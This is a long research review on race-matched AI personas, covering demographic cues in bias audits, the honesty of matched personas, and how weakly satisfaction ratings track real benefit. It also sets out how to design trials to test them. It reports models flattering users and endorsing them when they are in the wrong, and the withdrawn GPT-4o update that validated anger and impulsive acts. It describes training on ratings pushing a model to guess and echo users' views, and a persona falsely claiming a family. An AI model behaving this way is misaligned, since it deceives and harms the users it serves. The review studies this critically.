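A developer can signal that a persona is Black with a name, a way of speaking or a direct statement. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar cues about the user's race have the same effect at different strengths, using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through a first name, African American English, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how each cue changed the answers of GPT-5.2 and two smaller models.

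If two signals worked the same way, they would shift the answers to the same questions in the same direction. The correlation between the shifts was 0.99 for two lists of Black names, 0.84 for names and explicit labels, and only about 0.49 for dialect and the other signals.

Some of that difference may be noise. The researchers averaged each question's result over many names but had only one dialect version of it, and random variation in that version lowers the correlation. Noise is a less likely explanation for why the direction of the racial gap changed between signals. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, Black users appeared to get higher answers (such as a bigger salary, or more often a "yes") with at least one signal and lower answers with another, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. An audit using a single signal would have reached a different conclusion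 from the majority of signals about a third of the time. With so many requests, though, even a very small gap can be statistically significant.

Dialect may work differently from a label because it changes the question's wording and grammar as well as hinting at race. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from a label but only 10% of the time from dialect. One of the smaller models never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. That model appears to have reacted to the language rather than to an inference about the user's race.

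*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six persona cues across seven models and found that they were highly correlated overall, but different enough to change conclusions about bias. Dialect may be the outlier.

All these signals described the user. A persona's own name or dialect could have different effects, but there is no reason to assume they would be more consistent. A company that tests a persona called Tyrone and finds no change in its advice would therefore still need to test one that speaks African American English. The company also has a reason to prefer a name to a label. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models simulating different groups gave answers that were somewhat harder to tell apart when the prompt used names or an interview format, although a classifier could still usually identify the group.

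### Is a matched persona a deception?

A chatbot that says "as a Black woman, I've been ignored by doctors too" is telling the user something false, and the user may trust it because of an experience it never had. This objection is most serious where matching the user's identity seems most likely to help. If Black men in Oakland took a doctor's advice because they believed he shared their history, a chatbot could only get the same result by making them falsely believe that it shared their history too.

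Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that expert personas may lead users to overestimate a model whose accuracy can change with its name. A matched persona could also lead users to trust the model too much by seeming to understand their situation.

The reply is that speaking in a certain style doesn't amount to claiming an identity, just as a satnav's Irish accent doesn't claim that the device is Irish. If an app tells users that they are talking to an AI and lets them choose how it sounds, a familiar dialect need not give anyone a false belief. On the reading that Wang, Beeghly and colleagues suggest, a chatbot's portrait may mean only that the developer had people like the user in mind, which is honest if the developer did.

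This reply works for voices, names and dialects, but not for invented life histories. Meta's Liv persona claimed to be a mother of two, which is false even with an "AI" label. Models easily produce such details, as the Penn State personas did when asked to describe themselves. A developer who wants an honest matched persona would have to instruct the model not to claim a family, a childhood or an experience of racism, and check that it doesn't start doing so in long conversations.

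Disclosure also may not remove the persona's influence, because a user who knows that the doctor on the screen is software may still find a familiar face more persuasive. Whether that is manipulation depends partly on what the persona is persuading the user to do, and designers disagree about what counts. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (2026) describes a workshop on robot personas where one group considered deception a normal part of robot design whose ethics depend on context, while another wanted more care with vulnerable users.

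A company could test how much its persona's benefit depends on a false belief by reminding some users, just before they decide, that the character is software with no race and no past. If the benefit disappears for those users, it came from a belief the company had no right to let them hold.

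## How closely do satisfaction ratings track real benefit from AI assistants?

A company that gave its users matched personas would probably judge them like any other change to its assistant, by whether users liked them. It can easily count how many people gave a thumbs-up to advice about back pain, but it rarely finds out whether their pain improved.

A few research teams have collected both satisfaction ratings and results from the same users. Sometimes users gave the more effective assistant higher ratings, sometimes they gave the less effective one higher ratings, and sometimes the ratings were only weakly related to the results.

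### How companies judge and train assistants

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good replies, then uses reinforcement learning to make it more likely to write replies that score well on a set of reward signals. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they prefer side by side, and how they use the product.

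Developers commonly turn side-by-side choices into a score with this formula:

probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The scores are adjusted until the formula reproduces people's choices as closely as possible. If people choose one reply over another 73% of the time, the preferred reply scores one point higher. The scores don't reflect why people chose it, so a reply can gain the same point by being correct or by being flattering.

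All these methods measure liking at or near the moment of use. People usually click thumbs up or down before they have acted on the advice, and they fill in satisfaction scales when the conversation ends. In a side-by-side comparison, they see two replies but not the results of following each one. Return visits come later and can be a sign of benefit, as when someone goes back to a chatbot that fixed their spreadsheet, but people also go back out of habit or because they enjoy the praise.

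### Directions to the embassy

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 470 Americans to imagine arriving in an unfamiliar city without a phone or documents and to find their embassy on a map. A friendly GPT-4.1 chatbot guided 155 of them, and a curt one guided 157. The other 158 clicked through written instructions instead. Participants had eight minutes and then chose one of 15 buildings, and nobody told them whether they were right. Those who had used a chatbot then answered 19 questions about the conversation, which gave a total satisfaction score from 19 to 133.

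| | Friendly chatbot | Direct chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction | 101.9 | 95.9 |
| Found the embassy | 76% | 62% |

Users were more satisfied with the chatbot that worked better (*d* = 0.36), so a company choosing between the two by satisfaction alone would have picked the more effective one.

For individual users, however, satisfaction was a poor guide to success. Derner and colleagues found that people who located the embassy were only 2.3 points more satisfied than people who didn't (95% interval −1.6 to 6.2; about a seventh of a standard deviation), after adjusting for chatbot style, gender and frequency of chatbot use. Participants also rated the two chatbots about equally when asked directly whether the chatbot had helped them solve the task. This isn't surprising, since they didn't know whether they had solved it.

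Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied but less likely to find the embassy. Each step up a seven-point scale of chatbot use was associated with 2.6 more points of satisfaction and about 15% lower odds of success. For a woman with the direct chatbot, the published model predicts a 69% chance of success at the bottom of the scale and 45% at the top. The researchers suggest that frequent users rely on the chatbot and check the map less. That is plausible, but the link with success is only just significant (p = 0.04), and frequent users may differ in other ways. If the link is real, a company that gets most of its feedback from its keenest users is relying on the most misleading satisfaction ratings.

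The group with written instructions did best. Derner and colleagues think this is because a conversation takes effort that a simple task doesn't justify. But the written instructions also included details, such as which church was the right one, that the researchers had told both chatbots to reveal only when asked.

Besides giving the two chatbots different tones, the researchers told the friendly one to repeat the directions to confused users and make sure they understood, and told the direct one not to suggest any clarification. Users may have liked the friendly chatbot's warmth and benefited from its repetition.

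### Chatbots that ask for money

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, found that ratings predicted what individuals did, but not which chatbot got better results. In the study, 360 people in the UK and the European Union each talked for three minutes to one of eight GPT-4o chatbots raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbots were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Afterwards, each person decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

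People who thought more highly of their fundraiser gave more. An extra point of trust went with an extra €0.97, and an extra point of perceived competence with €0.92. Participants rated the pessimistic fundraisers 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 points lower on competence, so one would expect those fundraisers to raise less:

0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 ≈ €0.55 less per person

They raised slightly more, but the difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.05), and the differences among all eight personalities were not significant (p = 0.07).

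Generous people may rate any fundraiser kindly. Participants also gave their ratings after deciding on a donation, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the fundraiser to fit that decision. Either would produce a correlation between trust and donations even if making a fundraiser more trustworthy didn't increase donations. So if a company's most satisfied users get the best results, it still can't assume that a more likeable persona would improve everyone's results.

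This outcome measured persuasion, not benefit to the user. The researchers had told the fundraisers to invent realistic statistics and stories, so a larger donation was hardly a sign of good service.

### Do people know how much AI helps them?

People can misjudge even something as concrete as how long their work takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers working on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

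| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

By these figures, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the programmers believed it had taken 48. The interval around the measured result is wide, from 2% to 39% more time, but even the low end is a slowdown, while the programmers believed AI had sped them up.

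These programmers got good feedback on their work, since they could run the code and colleagues usually reviewed it. But nobody did the same task twice, so they never saw how long it would have taken without AI. Waiting for a model to write code may also be less tiring than writing it, and they may have mistaken less effort for less time.

The slowdown applies to those programmers and the tools of early 2025. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial inside a company, had already found developers about 21% faster with AI. METR, the evaluation organisation that ran the 2025 experiment, began another that August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the ten who had taken part before now needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that the 47 newcomers needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

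METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR thinks programmers probably were faster with AI by early 2026. If so, their belief that AI speeds them up is now correct, though they may be no better at judging its effect.

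Programmers seem to have some idea of which tasks AI is good for, even when they misjudge the size of the gain. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the new data and estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall, though the data have the same selection problems.

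In a separate METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed gains and value gains can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project doesn't need one.

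Even the figures for value may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. However, METR knows of only one study that compared felt and measured gains in the same people, the one with 16 programmers, and nobody knows how large the gap is with current tools.

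Pupils can similarly misjudge their learning. In 2024 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam that nobody could use it for. They didn't think they had learned any less. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

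### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophantic advice can please users and harm them for the same reason. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

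Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

| | Imagined disputes | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher after endorsement | 25% higher |
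| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

Across the three experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also said they were more likely to return for similar advice, by 13% in the live conversations. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault when writing to the other person in the dispute after criticism, compared with 50% after endorsement.

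These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more conciliatory. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, and someone who did nothing wrong may not need to apologise. The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined disputes, where outside readers had judged the person to be wrong. The researchers didn't follow participants to see whether anyone reconciled.

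In one of the experiments on imagined disputes, making replies warm and human-like rather than neutral and machine-like had no significant effect on whether people felt they were right or on their willingness to repair the relationship. In the other, participants who were told that the AI-written reply came from a person rated it higher and trusted it more, but it influenced them no more than it did those who knew it came from an AI.

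The apparent source changed people's ratings, and the content changed their judgement. A matched face might likewise raise ratings without changing what users do with the advice. Matched opinions could change both the ratings and what users do, because they alter what the chatbot says. But Cheng and colleagues didn't test matched identities, and in Oakland a doctor's race did change what patients accepted.

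### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Most experiments on chatbots last less than an hour, which is too short to show whether first impressions persist. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the chatbot tried to form a relationship by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by a factor from −1 to +1, to the model's internal activity. The chatbot joked, described feelings and showed interest in the user at the positive end of the scale, and was cold and formal at the negative end.

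In the first conversation, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19:

(0.17 + 0.19) × 19 sessions ≈ 7 points

About half of the change therefore came from people getting tired of the friendly chatbot and half from people coming to like the cold one more. A company that tested the two for a day would have overestimated the lasting difference almost threefold.

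Participants did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. The average difference was 0.2 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 2.3, and it stayed about the same all month. When researchers asked about enjoyment and usefulness separately, people gave different answers. A company that asks only for a thumbs-up can't tell whether it is measuring enjoyment or usefulness.

Participants became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. They were sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points) and relied on the chatbot more (by 2.7 points). Yet Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. Attached users are likely to return, so return visits could make a chatbot look successful even if its users are no better off.

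Sadness at parting increased mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may not show steadily growing attachment. The sample represented the adult population rather than people looking for a companion. Lonely users might benefit more, which an average over everyone could hide.

The researchers also gave some versions of the chatbot access to the user's earlier conversations. This had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. It suggests that remembering users isn't enough to make them rate a chatbot more highly, though this comparison didn't test a matched persona.

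### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users had liked in the company's own tests, but began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own, but believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

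Before the release, automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead because users had responded well, which it later called the wrong decision. The Decoder reported that the company admitted it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback and underestimated how users' preferences develop over time.

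OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, so its account doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Still, the account shows that a model can pass a trial based on ratings and use even though its own developer soon judges it harmful.

OpenAI also said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. That is a reasonable argument for offering several personas, but if OpenAI chooses them by the same ratings, it could make the same mistake with each one.

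### When do ratings and results agree?

Ratings should work best when users can see whether the assistant succeeded before they rate it. OpenAI finds thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean that something went wrong. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can test it immediately, but someone who asks whether to apologise to a sister may not find out for months whether the advice was good, and can only rate how it sounded.

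But people can see the result and still misjudge how much the AI helped. The programmers knew their code worked but misjudged whether AI had saved them time, because they didn't know how long the same work would have taken without it. Similarly, a patient who recovers after talking to a matched chatbot can't know how they would have done with an unmatched one.

Satisfaction can track benefit even when users get no feedback on their results. In the embassy experiment, users preferred the more effective chatbot without learning whether they had found the right building. The instructions that made it pleasant probably also made it clearer. Satisfaction and benefit can coincide when a likeable feature, such as patience, is part of good help, but they conflict when an assistant is sycophantic, because people like being told they did nothing wrong whether or not it is true.

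Having someone other than the user judge the work may also help. In the advertising experiment described earlier, strangers rated ads that people had made with AI agents, and the higher-rated ads did better on X. The strangers saw only the finished ads, so their ratings didn't reflect how much people had enjoyed making them.

These explanations come from comparing very different studies, and none of the experiments varied the feedback. Derner and colleagues' task would suit an experiment that does. Researchers could tell half the participants whether they had found the embassy before asking how satisfied they were, then check whether satisfaction tracked success more closely in that group.

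### Could training on ratings produce a matched persona?

If users give a chatbot higher ratings for agreeing with them, training on those ratings could teach it to work out what each user thinks and agree with it, even if nobody at the company intended this.

Suppose half of users support higher taxes on the rich and half oppose them, and that people give a thumbs-up to 70% of replies that share their view and 50% of replies that don't. A chatbot that always takes the same side gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time. Now suppose another chatbot guesses the user's view from their messages, is right 80% of the time, and agrees with whatever it guesses:

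0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, so it would favour guessing. A stored profile would make the guesses more accurate and the reward larger. A strong enough reward for accuracy or balance could prevent this, which is roughly the role OpenAI says its main signal played before the update.

The same process could lead a model to imitate a user's dialect or background, but only if users reward it for doing so, and the evidence that they would is much weaker than for opinions. The speakers of African American English in the experiment described earlier preferred a model that wrote in standard English, so training on their ratings would discourage it from matching their dialect. Few people want answers tailored to their race, either. Ratings are therefore more likely to make a chatbot agree with its users' opinions than imitate their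 identity.

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed the kind of side-by-side choices that developers use for training, and found that agreeing with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that language models tend to give political answers that fit the views of the person described in an invented biography. But models with no training on human feedback did this too, so ratings can't be the only cause of this tendency. Models may also learn it from ordinary text, in which people often talk to others who agree with them.

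Cheng and colleagues write that training for immediate satisfaction has "likely already shifted" models towards appeasing users, but they infer this from what their participants preferred. They did not train a model on ratings to test it. The GPT-4o episode is the closest to a direct observation of such a shift in a widely used product, though several things changed at once.

The same mechanism could also make a model adopt its users' identities, but neither OpenAI nor Cheng and colleagues tested this. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model, one with users' ratings and one without, and asking both the same questions, worded as people of different ages, regions and backgrounds would word them. If the copy trained on ratings shifted its manner toward each user's more than the other copy did, the ratings would have caused the difference.

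## How should a matched persona be tested?

Suppose a company has a chatbot that coaches people to quit smoking, and wants to know whether users do better with a persona of their own race. The company can easily define the outcome as whether the user is still smoking six months later, and can check it with a saliva test.

The company should recruit both Black and White smokers and randomly assign each of them to one of the same two coaches, one Black and one White. A simpler trial would recruit only Black smokers, but if the Black coach did better, the reason might just be that it was the better-made character, as the Black ALEX may have been.

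### Crossing users with personas

Imagine that the trial produced these quit rates:

| | Black coach | White coach |
|---|---|---|
| Black users | 24% | 20% |
| White users | 22% | 18% |

Black users did 4 points better with a coach of their own race, but White users did 4 points worse with a coach of theirs. The Black coach was better for everyone, and similarity made no difference:

effect of matching = ½ × [(24 − 20) + (18 − 22)] = 0

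Statisticians call this an interaction, because it measures how far the effect of the coach's race depends on the user's race. It differs from the persona's average effect, which here is 4 points in favour of the Black coach. Ju and Aral tested interactions by randomising their agents' traits and measuring people's own. By contrast, *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes an experiment that gave 9,586 new users of the chatbot Agnes AI either a warm or a neutral persona for 18 days. Comparing those two groups shows which persona works better on average, but not whether some users need a different one.

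This distinction affects how to interpret the trial in *The Effect of Racial Concordance on Patient Trust in Online Videos* (Loeb, Ravenell and colleagues, 2023). The researchers showed 2,904 Black and White adults a video about prostate cancer, with Black and White presenters reading the same scripts. Among Black viewers, 72.7% had high trust in a video with a Black presenter, compared with 64.3% for one with a White presenter. White viewers showed no significant difference, a pattern the researchers had predicted.

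But White viewers also trusted the Black presenters slightly more often than the White presenters (76.8% compared with 73.7%). By the formula above, matching raised trust by about 2.7 percentage points, while the Black presenters had an average advantage of about 5.8 points. The published odds ratios for Black and White viewers, 1.48 and 1.18, do not differ significantly (p ≈ 0.18, calculated from their intervals). The trial is good evidence that Black viewers trusted these Black presenters more, but weak evidence that similarity was the reason.

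The two effects can also be opposite. *Evaluation of online videos to engage viewers and support decision-making* reports that viewers were less likely to finish a video about COVID-19 vaccination if a Black or Hispanic doctor introduced it than if a White doctor did. Yet viewers of the same race as the doctor had 1.89 times the odds of finishing. A team that looked only at the averages would have dropped the Black and Hispanic doctors, even for viewers of the same race. In a mostly White audience, a White doctor's general popularity also makes matching look effective, so researchers have to estimate both effects together.

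The company also needs a neutral coach with no stated identity. If Black users quit as often with the neutral coach as with the Black one, but more often with the White one, the company only has to avoid a mismatch. Removing the coach's face would change more than its identity, but a cartoon animal would get around this. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) describes a companion chatbot for which some users picked one of seven cartoon animals. The company should ask some users what race they think the neutral coach is, because they may hear a default voice as White.

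### Separating the face from the advice

In half of the trial, the model should write its advice from a prompt that leaves out which coach the user sees, and the app should add the name, portrait and voice afterwards. Any effect of matching in this half comes from the identity cue. In the other half, the prompt instructs the model to act as the coach, so the identity can change the advice as well. If matching raises the quit rate by 1 point in the first half and 3 points in the second, about 2 of the 3 points come from different advice, which the company could then offer with any coach persona.

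Even in the first half, the advice won't be identical. Users may tell one coach more than another, and the model will respond to what they say. Any resulting difference in advice is part of the cue's effect, just as longer conversations may have been part of the Black doctors' effect in Oakland.

Researchers can test human messengers in the same way. *PROmotion of COvid-19 VA(X)ccination in the Emergency Department*, a trial protocol, describes five videos with the same message and different pairs of doctors. Two of the videos feature Latino doctors, one in English and one in Spanish. Randomly assigning bilingual patients to watch one of those two would separate the effect of the language from that of the doctors' ethnicity.

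The company should make several Black coaches and several White coaches, and vary how it signals their race. With only one of each, users might be responding to a particular voice or smile rather than to race. Tonneau and colleagues found that the shifts in a model's answers were more similar for Black and White users identified by the same type of signal (a correlation of 0.98) than for users of the same race identified by different signals (0.66).

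### Letting some users choose

To find out whether it should let users choose their coach instead of assigning one, the company can first randomise people into two groups, then let one group choose and assign coaches at random in the other. *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* (Walter, Turner and colleagues, 2017) shows how to analyse this two-stage design.

Suppose 60% of the choosing group pick a matched coach and 25% of them quit, while 40% pick an unmatched coach and 20% of them quit. In the assigned group, 21% quit with a matched coach and 20% with an unmatched one. Because the first step was random, the assigned group should contain the same mix of preferences, so one can work out the two missing results (marked with asterisks):

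| | Would choose a match (60%) | Would choose no match (40%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a matched coach | 25% | 15%* | 21% |
| Gets an unmatched coach | 20%* | 20% | 20% |

For example, the quit rate among people who get a match they wouldn't have chosen is (21 − 0.6 × 25) / 0.4 = 15%.

Walter and colleagues distinguish three effects:

- The treatment effect is the average benefit of a match, here 1 point.
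- The preference effect is the average gain from getting the coach one would have chosen, here 5 points.
- The selection effect is the difference between the two kinds of people whichever coach they get, also 5 points here.

If the company matched everyone, 21% would quit. If it let everyone choose, 23% would (0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 20). Comparing people who chose a match with people who didn't would suggest that a match lowers the quit rate by 5 percentage points, but that gap combines the coach's effect with differences between the two groups.

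This arithmetic works only if choosing a coach has no effect in itself. If picking a coach makes people more committed, the company would mistake that for a benefit of the coach they picked. It could check by asking another group which coach they want and then assigning coaches at random. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people to choose between an AI and a human stranger, then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute text conversation about an emotional experience.

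People were more satisfied with the AI than with a human, by 1.22 points if they had asked for the AI and by 0.52 points if they had asked for a human. The preference effect is therefore (1.22 − 0.52) / 2 = 0.35 points. Another language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not the user had chosen it, so users seem to have rated similar replies differently. Shi and colleagues measured the experience, not whether people felt better later. In the tutoring experiments, free choice did not improve learning.

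The two-stage design requires a large sample. Under Walter and colleagues' formula, estimating the preference effect takes four times as many people as a simple comparison of the same precision if users split evenly between two coaches, and about 40 times as many if nine in ten choose the same coach. The sample must also be larger if many users have no preference. In one medical trial they discuss, 69% of the people offered a choice had no preference. At that level, the trial would again need about 40 times as many people, even if the rest split evenly.

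### How many people?

For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if there is one. Using Cabral and Smith's averages for therapists:

| What the trial measures | *d* | People per group |
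|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.63 | 40 |
| Perception | 0.32 | 154 |
| Outcome | 0.09 | 1,940 |

The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an outcome effect one seventh the size of the preference effect takes about 49 times as many people.

A trial sized to detect preference, with 40 people per group, would have only about a 7% chance of detecting an outcome effect of 0.09, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive. A significant result would have to be at least 0.44, nearly five times the true effect, so the trial would greatly exaggerate any benefit it found. Most of the tutoring experiments had fewer than 350 participants in total.

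An effect of 0.09 could still be worth having, because matching adds almost no cost. If 20 in every 100 users quit with an unmatched coach, about 23 would quit with a matched one.

In the crossed trial, half of the users have a matched persona and half don't, so everyone's results help measure the effect of matching. The trial therefore needs about 3,880 people, plus 1,940 for the neutral coach. Testing whether matching helps one half of the users more than the other takes about 15,500 people, four times the 3,880, to detect a difference of 0.09. Testing whether matching helps more when the model writes in character takes the same number.

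These numbers are realistic for online services. Agnes AI assigned its 9,586 users on a single day. Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues (2021) aimed for 20,000 people in their trial of COVID-19 videos, *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages*, to detect effects of 0.05. They randomised the doctor's race for both Black and White viewers, and showed the control group videos on other health topics by the same kinds of doctors. The COVID-19 videos improved viewers' knowledge, but tailoring them to Black viewers, including through the doctor's race, made no detectable difference to knowledge or individual behaviour. Most of the analysis included 18,223 people, so this null result is much more informative than one from a small experiment, although watching three videos is very different from spending months with a coach.

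### Can satisfaction stand in for quitting?

A company would save time and money if it could measure users' satisfaction after a week instead of whether they smoke after six months. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate can replace the real outcome only if a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*).

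Researchers usually turn this into four conditions, as in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis. The table applies them to racial matching.

| Condition | Satisfaction with a chatbot | Alliance with a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Matching improves the outcome | Not shown | A very small difference (0.09), without randomisation |
| Matching improves the surrogate | Sometimes | Probably, since clients rate matched therapists higher (0.20) |
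| The surrogate predicts the outcome | Weakly, in the embassy experiment | Yes (a correlation of 0.278) |
| Matching has no effect on the outcome beyond its effect on the surrogate | Not tested | Not tested |

Satisfaction doesn't qualify as an outcome measure. It would have missed the effect of the Black doctors in Oakland, and in the experiments on sycophantic advice it was higher for the advice that had worse effects.

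Alliance is a better candidate. If clients' higher ratings of matched therapists work like the alliance, they could account for about 60% of the outcome effect, but Prentice's last condition requires them to account for all of it. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this requirement very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. The last condition can also be too easy to pass. Researchers often check whether the treatment effect stops being significant after they adjust for the surrogate, and an effect as small as 0.09 may lose significance just because the trial is small.

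Weir and Taylor describe a more practical approach, which combines many trials to check whether individuals with better surrogate scores have better outcomes, and whether the trials in which treatment improved the surrogate most also show the largest gains in outcome. A company choosing a persona needs the second relationship to hold, and the charity fundraising experiment suggests that the first doesn't guarantee it. With enough trials, researchers can calculate how large a gain in the surrogate has to be before it reliably predicts a gain in the outcome, but there are far too few trials of matched personas to do this.

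For the smoking coach, not smoking at four weeks would be a better surrogate than satisfaction, because anyone who stays off cigarettes for six months must first stay off them for four weeks. Some people who reach four weeks will still relapse.

### People who leave

The company should count everyone it assigned to a coach, including those who never opened the app. If it counts only people who finished the programme, a coach that drives away the least motivated smokers will appear to have the best quit rate.

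Trials of smoking programmes usually count people who can't be reached as still smoking. This is cautious when the groups are equally easy to reach, but users may be more willing to answer the follow-up if they like their coach. Suppose 20% of users quit in both groups, and researchers reach 80% of users with a matched coach but only 70% of the others. They will record quit rates of 16% and 14%, even though matching made no difference to quitting. Paying people to take the final test and having someone other than the coach contact them would reduce this problem.

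Even a very large trial can lose its ability to detect small effects when participants drop out. Torres and colleagues could follow up only 6,217 people a few days later. They lost similar shares of the people they tried to contact in the video group (about 52%) and the control group (about 51%), and they weighted the remaining participants to resemble the original sample. But the smallest effect they could reliably detect rose to 0.095, slightly more than the average benefit of matching in therapy.

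Follow-up should continue after users lose access to the coach, since someone who stays off cigarettes while it sends daily messages may relapse when the messages stop. Similarly, students who use a study assistant should take an exam without it. The company should also ask whether users still turn to other people for help. In a 28-day study with 981 participants, Shi and colleagues found that daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

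Before the trial, the company should publish which subgroups it will examine. With 20 independent subgroups, chance alone would produce at least one significant result 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The company could sensibly choose users who distrust doctors and users who say beforehand that they want a match. Comparing Black with White users is less informative because, as with ALEX, if the Black coaches were better made, matching would appear to benefit Black users more.

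### What simulated users can replace

Trials with thousands of smokers are slow, so developers often test chatbots on other language models that play the user. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 806 tasks in areas such as health, coding and travel. Each simulated user had a private card describing their needs and manner, and a neutral user without a card served as a reference. The researchers scored task success separately from how well the chatbot met the user's expressed needs.

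The two scores often diverged. Of the coding conversations that produced a working program and had a score for needs, 43.8% left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. In health, GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 out of 100 for meeting users' requests but 41 for covering the questions it should have asked. A developer could add matched and unmatched personas to this kind of test to learn, before anyone used them, whether the Black coach gives different advice from the White one or claims to have had a childhood.

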